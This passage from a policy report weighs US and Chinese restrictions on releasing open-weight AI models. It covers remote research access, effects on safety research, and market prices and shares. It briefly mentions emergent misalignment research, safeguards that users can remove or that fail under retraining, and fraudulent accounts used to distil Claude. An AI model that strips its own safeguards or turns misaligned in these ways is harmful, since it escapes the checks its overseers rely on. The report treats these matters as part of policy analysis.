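Casper and colleagues describe ways to let people use a model without giving them all of it. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server and let users run the rest, but attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. A developer could also encrypt the whole model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

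Shared infrastructure looks more practical for research on models' internals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models running on its servers. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free program that sends it to the server as a list of operations to carry out while the model runs. The server returns only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, a few lines of code made a Llama model complete "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie" by increasing the activation of three neurons. Several people can use the same copy of a model at once, so they do not each need the hardware to run it.

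NDIF was designed for open models, and its users do not need a developer's approval to publish what they find. A company could offer a similar service for a model whose weights it was holding back, but it would decide who got access and could set conditions on publication. Miller and colleagues note that companies have a reason to limit such access, because it can expose trade secrets. To support tests of safeguards, the company would also have to let outsiders use its servers to train the model to be dangerous, and it would probably allow only a few trusted teams to do so. Researchers could replicate a result exactly only while the company kept the same version of the model running.

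### Does open release help safety enough?

One argument against worrying much about this loss is that many researchers use open weights to make models more capable or cheaper to run. Their results also help people who have no interest in safety, including those who would misuse a model. Miller and colleagues describe a project in which researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry data, and one of the models outperformed GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. In 27 per cent of the papers that needed weights, researchers compressed a model so that it required less computing power.

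Some of the best-known safety research did not depend on open release. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment partly through a hosted service, OpenAI's staff explained it in GPT-4o, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. Many studies of models' internals also use weak models, so a halt to open releases might slow capability research more than safety research.

But company researchers build on outside work. Wang and colleagues followed up a discovery by Betley's team, and other researchers used open models to find out how common the effect was and how to prevent it. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Companies could do all this work themselves, but they would be checking their own products. Safeguards that looked strong in their inventors' tests have repeatedly failed, which is a good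 reason not to rely on companies to check themselves.

Open release can also spread safety improvements. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model, and calls for more open research and tools. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. New safeguards would then reach other countries with each release. This would work only if the safeguards survived retraining, and so far they mostly have not.

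Nobody seems to have measured whether open weights speed up safety research more than capability research. How much a halt on releases would harm safety research would depend heavily on how long it lasted. A 60-day hold would delay outside work on a new model by about two months, and would do less harm if the developer gave some teams remote access in the meantime. Under an indefinite halt, independent researchers would eventually be testing safeguards on models much weaker than the ones people were using.

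## Who would gain and lose in the AI market

A halt on open-weight releases would also affect AI prices. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These hosts did not pay for the training, so competition pushes their prices towards the cost of running the model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, report that only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold the closed model GPT-5 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, while 16 companies sold the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 there.

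Open models also limit what closed developers can charge customers who have never used an open model, because those customers could switch to one. For companies that use a gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, switching can take one line of code.

Companies can also fine-tune an open model on their own records without anyone's permission and keep that version for as long as they like, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or retire it. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, an American hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone.

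### Prices and market shares

The table shows what customers paid per token through the cloud company Vercel's gateway in July 2026, based on Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so the figures leave out any discounts.

| Models | Price per token, compared with the gateway's average |
|---|---|
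| All Anthropic models | 2.2 times the average |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest | Just over two-thirds |
| Four Chinese open-weight developers together | About a quarter |
| OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano | A sixth |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | A sixteenth |

The four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) processed 36 per cent of the gateway's tokens that month but received 8.6 per cent of spending. Anthropic processed 30 per cent of tokens and received 65 per cent of spending. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work customers send to each model. The price gap is smaller among the best models. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general benchmark index, at 60 per cent of the price.

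Open models have gained customers quickly since then. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they processed 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens in August and took 14 per cent of estimated spending. In October the German news site heise online (2026) reported that their share of tokens had passed 70 per cent.

Large companies have moved more slowly. Databricks, which sells data software, tracks anonymised traffic from thousands of businesses that use its gateway. Open models' share of the tokens in that traffic rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent by November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

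Chinese models dominate OpenRouter, but its figures cover only part of the market. In the week to 22 November, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and together processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that these figures leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, chatbots and models that companies run themselves. OpenRouter's total traffic that week was about 30 trillion tokens a day, less than Fireworks processes for customised models. Lambert calls every current measure of open models' use "incredibly imprecise".

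### How much open models save customers

Nagle and Yue estimated how much more customers could save by using open models. They studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models processed about 80 per cent of tokens and took over 95 per cent of revenue, although open models cost 84 per cent less on average. They calculated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent if customers had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed one they used. The same reduction across an estimated $35.1 billion market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

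Nagle and Yue estimated that moving existing users of open models to closed ones would cost between $350 million and $1.23 billion. That is closer to the direct cost of losing open models in 2025 than their figure of $24.8 billion, which is money customers could have saved by switching to open models but didn't. The cost would be higher now because far more companies use open models, and higher still if closed developers raised their prices once they no longer had to compete with them. A halt on new releases would cost less at first, since customers could keep the models they already had.

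The larger estimate also assumes that models with matching benchmark scores are interchangeable. Customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, data protection or distrust of Chinese developers. Nagle and Yue accept this and say they can't separate these reasons from habit or the cost of switching. In Mozilla's survey, developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and those who had given up on open models tended to blame operational problems rather than price. Some of the $24.8 billion would therefore have been spent on engineers' time.

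OpenRouter handled less than 1 per cent of the market, and its users are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Nagle and Yue think their estimate is too low because other customers are probably even less inclined to try open models. The estimate also leaves out the value of fine-tuning and of the research that open models make possible.

Customers also seem to switch between models more readily than they did in 2025. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that summer, only 11 per cent of teams had changed suppliers in the past year, and closed models handled 87 per cent of companies' AI workloads, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. A year later, three-quarters of the heavier users of Vercel's gateway moved at least a tenth of their traffic between models in a single month. Customers have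 probably already made some of the savings that Nagle and Yue described.

### Prices that were falling anyway

Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 60 in 45 months, or roughly a factor of three each year. Open models contributed, but so did better chips, more efficient training and competition among the closed developers. Nobody knows how fast prices would have fallen without open weights.

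It is hard to tell from Vercel's figures how much open-weight models lower prices. The average price per token on its gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July because customers switched to cheaper models, not all of them open. If they had kept the previous month's mix of models, the average would have stayed about the same. OpenAI's average price fell by 42 per cent because most of its new traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, a closed model. In August DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices, the first increase by an open-weight developer in Mozilla's records, but the gateway's average price still fell by another 23.2 per cent that month (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

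Open models seem to have put little pressure on the most expensive closed ones so far. Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times as much as those of all other developers in June and 4.4 times as much in July, even as open models gained share. Vercel concluded that companies were competing on price in "the part of the market with the least money in it".

Vercel estimates that open models' share of spending rose from under 4 per cent in June to 8.6 per cent in July and 14 per cent in August. Almost all of July's increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai. Their newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's and can do some of the long programming tasks that customers used to give only to closed models.

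### What customers did after the June order

Competitors quickly took advantage when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders, though it reached Vercel's gateway only on 16 June. The day after Z.ai's announcement, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases, and advertising by Sakana and Palantir, as responses to the shutdown order. But the order influenced at most the timing and the slogans, because training a large model takes longer than a day.

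Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives some idea of what customers did. When the order came, Fable 5 had been on sale for four days and was already getting 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available. During the shutdown, GLM-5.2's daily traffic grew about fiftyfold, from almost nothing. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June.

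Most of this evidence has another explanation. Use of any good new model grows quickly from a small base, and open models' share of tokens had been rising since April. Anthropic's share of spending had also been about 61 per cent in April, before Fable 5 existed, and was back at 65 per cent in July.

Vercel reported that Fable 5's daily traffic returned to almost exactly its earlier level when access resumed on 1 July, but that nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before. Few teams can have tried the model in four days, so most of its users in a full month were bound to be new, whether or not the first customers had left in protest. Vercel did not publish how many of the original teams came back, which would settle the question.

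Customers who chose Chinese models that summer mostly cited cost. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify used Chinese open models partly for the same reason. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order damaged trust among users around the world and that the damage will be hard to repair, but they offer no measurement of it. Governments and large companies sign long contracts, so any loss of trust among them might take years to appear in the data.

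Gateway customers often switch models. Vercel found that a model now has a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). A customer who leaves because of an 18-day shutdown can easily return, which suggests that a short restriction would do less lasting damage than a long or repeated one.

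### Three possible restrictions

The table gives the likely effect of three restrictions, assuming that each lasts for a year or more.

| Group | US halt on American open releases | US ban on hosting Chinese models | Chinese halt on open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Little gain | Gain in the US | Gain worldwide |
| American open-weight developers | Heavy loss | Gain | Largest gain |
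| Cloud companies | Small loss | Loss | Loss, unless American open models catch up |
| Chip companies | Small loss | Little change | Uncertain |
| Start-ups that use AI | Loss for those that can't use Chinese models | Higher costs | Older models or higher costs |
| Foreign governments seeking independence | More dependence on China | Little direct effect | Loss of their main supplier |

A halt on American open releases would barely help closed developers, because most of their open competitors are Chinese. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, the most-used American open model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 4.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's most-used model processed 77.8 trillion. OpenAI and Google would also have to stop publishing their own open models.

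The main losers would be companies such as Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Its first model, released in July, was open-weight and designed for customers to adapt. It could sell hosted access instead, but would then compete directly with much larger companies. Even a 60-day hold could be expensive, since most customers have usually moved on to something newer by the time a model is that old.

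A halt could also discourage companies from developing open models at all. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of developers' immediate costs, so developers must be publishing mainly for later rewards. A company that expected the government to hold back its best models would have less reason to bear those costs.

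Cloud companies would lose little under an American halt, because they could still rent out Chinese models. Nvidia is developing Nemotron in the hope that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips, but customers who run the Chinese model Qwen on Nvidia chips also add to that demand. Start-ups with military contracts would be worse off, since many have to avoid Chinese models. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have already built national models on Qwen, and an American halt would leave other governments with fewer alternatives to it.

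If Washington instead banned American companies from hosting Chinese models, OpenAI and Google would probably gain more of the traffic than Anthropic, because they sell very cheap models and Anthropic does not. Google has the most to win back. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from 24 per cent in June to 11 per cent in July, and in consumer products such as personal assistants, most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. But this traffic brings in little money. Anthropic would gain more from customers who had been using K3 or GLM-5.2 for difficult programming, if they could afford its prices.

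American open-weight developers would also gain, since many displaced customers would want another open model. For example, users processed 2.5 trillion tokens with Amazon's Ergo on OpenRouter in its first week. Hosting companies would lose their most popular models before American ones were as good. Chip companies would be less affected, because the replacement models also need chips.

Start-ups would pay more. At July's list prices, a company that moved from DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-5-Nano would have paid about 2.7 times as much per token. A start-up could avoid the ban by running a Chinese model on its own machines, but computing costs were the most common problem with open models in Mozilla's survey. Competitors abroad and foreign governments could keep renting the cheaper models, and those governments might turn to hosts outside the United States.

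A Chinese halt to open-weight releases would help the closed American developers most, because it would affect customers everywhere. Chinese developers could still compete, because the 2026 draft does not restrict hosted access. DeepSeek could keep new models closed and sell them through its own API. But each new Chinese model would have one seller instead of many. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, customers could look for another company hosting the same weights, but under a Chinese halt they could do this only with older models.

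American open-weight developers would take the lead in open models by default, though the lags given earlier suggest they would need about three months to match what China had already released. Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that when a country restricts its technology, foreign demand moves to competitors and tends to stay there. Jamison wanted American companies to benefit from China's restrictions, which they could do only if Washington let them publish their models.

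Hosting companies and start-ups would have to rely on ageing Chinese models until American ones improved. Chip companies might sell less to the hosts but more to closed developers that gained customers. Governments that had chosen Qwen to avoid depending on Washington could keep their existing models, but they had been depending on Beijing for new ones and would need another source. A few might train their own, as a public consortium in Switzerland has done, or pay a company such as Mistral, but neither option is likely to produce models that match the leading ones soon.

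### Would closed developers benefit from restrictions?

Critics of restrictions say that closed developers want protection from cheaper competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours free markets, argues that a ban on open-weight models would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". Closed developers do have a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explains that both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on the best AI staying scarce and profitable.

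Their public positions only partly fit this charge. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter opposing early restrictions on open weights, though CEPA notes that OpenAI signed some days after the first signatories. Anthropic did not sign. It also opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests and a government power to block unsafe releases in a June essay.

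Anthropic's proposal would apply to its own models, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that it is self-serving. But it would probably hold back open models more often, since users can remove their safeguards. That would help Anthropic, whose business depends on expensive closed models, though a sincere concern about misuse would lead to the same result. Companies on the other side also have a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run it on. These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments carefully, but they don't show whether the arguments are right.

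Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models, an objection that does not depend on safety. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Ball as calling them "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. A company may spend billions of dollars training a model. If a free one matches it within a few months, the company has only those months to recover the money, and investors will be less willing to pay for the next model. Ball expects a world of open weights to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

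The Center replies that private companies often pay for things they give away. Linux, a free operating system, copies many functions of Windows, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it and made their money from other products that Linux helped to sell. The Center also argues that free models threaten investment only if customers stop paying for the best ones, in which case the best models were not worth their price.

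The second part of this reply overlooks that a model can be worth a lot to society without making money for the company that trained it, if competitors can copy it cheaply. Governments grant patents on medicines for that reason. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because many companies could each pay to write a small part of it, while someone has to pay for a large training run all at once.

The evidence so far favours the Center more than Ball. Open models were only months behind closed ones throughout 2025 and early 2026, and investors still put enormous sums into OpenAI and Anthropic. Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose by 74 per cent between May and July, so closed developers could lose some share and still earn more. But if open models keep taking a larger share of spending, as they did that summer, Ball's argument will get stronger. People who think AI is advancing too fast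 might welcome a fall in investment, since it would slow progress.

Ball also describes China's open releases as partly an aggressive export strategy. This resembles a complaint about dumping, which means selling abroad below cost to damage another country's industry. The Center thinks such a complaint would be hard to prove, because a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to recover its losses later. But the company could give away weights until its competitors had left the market, then keep its next model closed. China's draft controls would allow that, although American companies could respond by publishing their own models.

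The Center says closed developers should first protect themselves against distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Center argues that the company running a service can detect this long before a regulator can, and that restricting open models would reduce the company's incentive to try. Better protection would also give closed developers more time to recover their training costs, without restricting access to open models.
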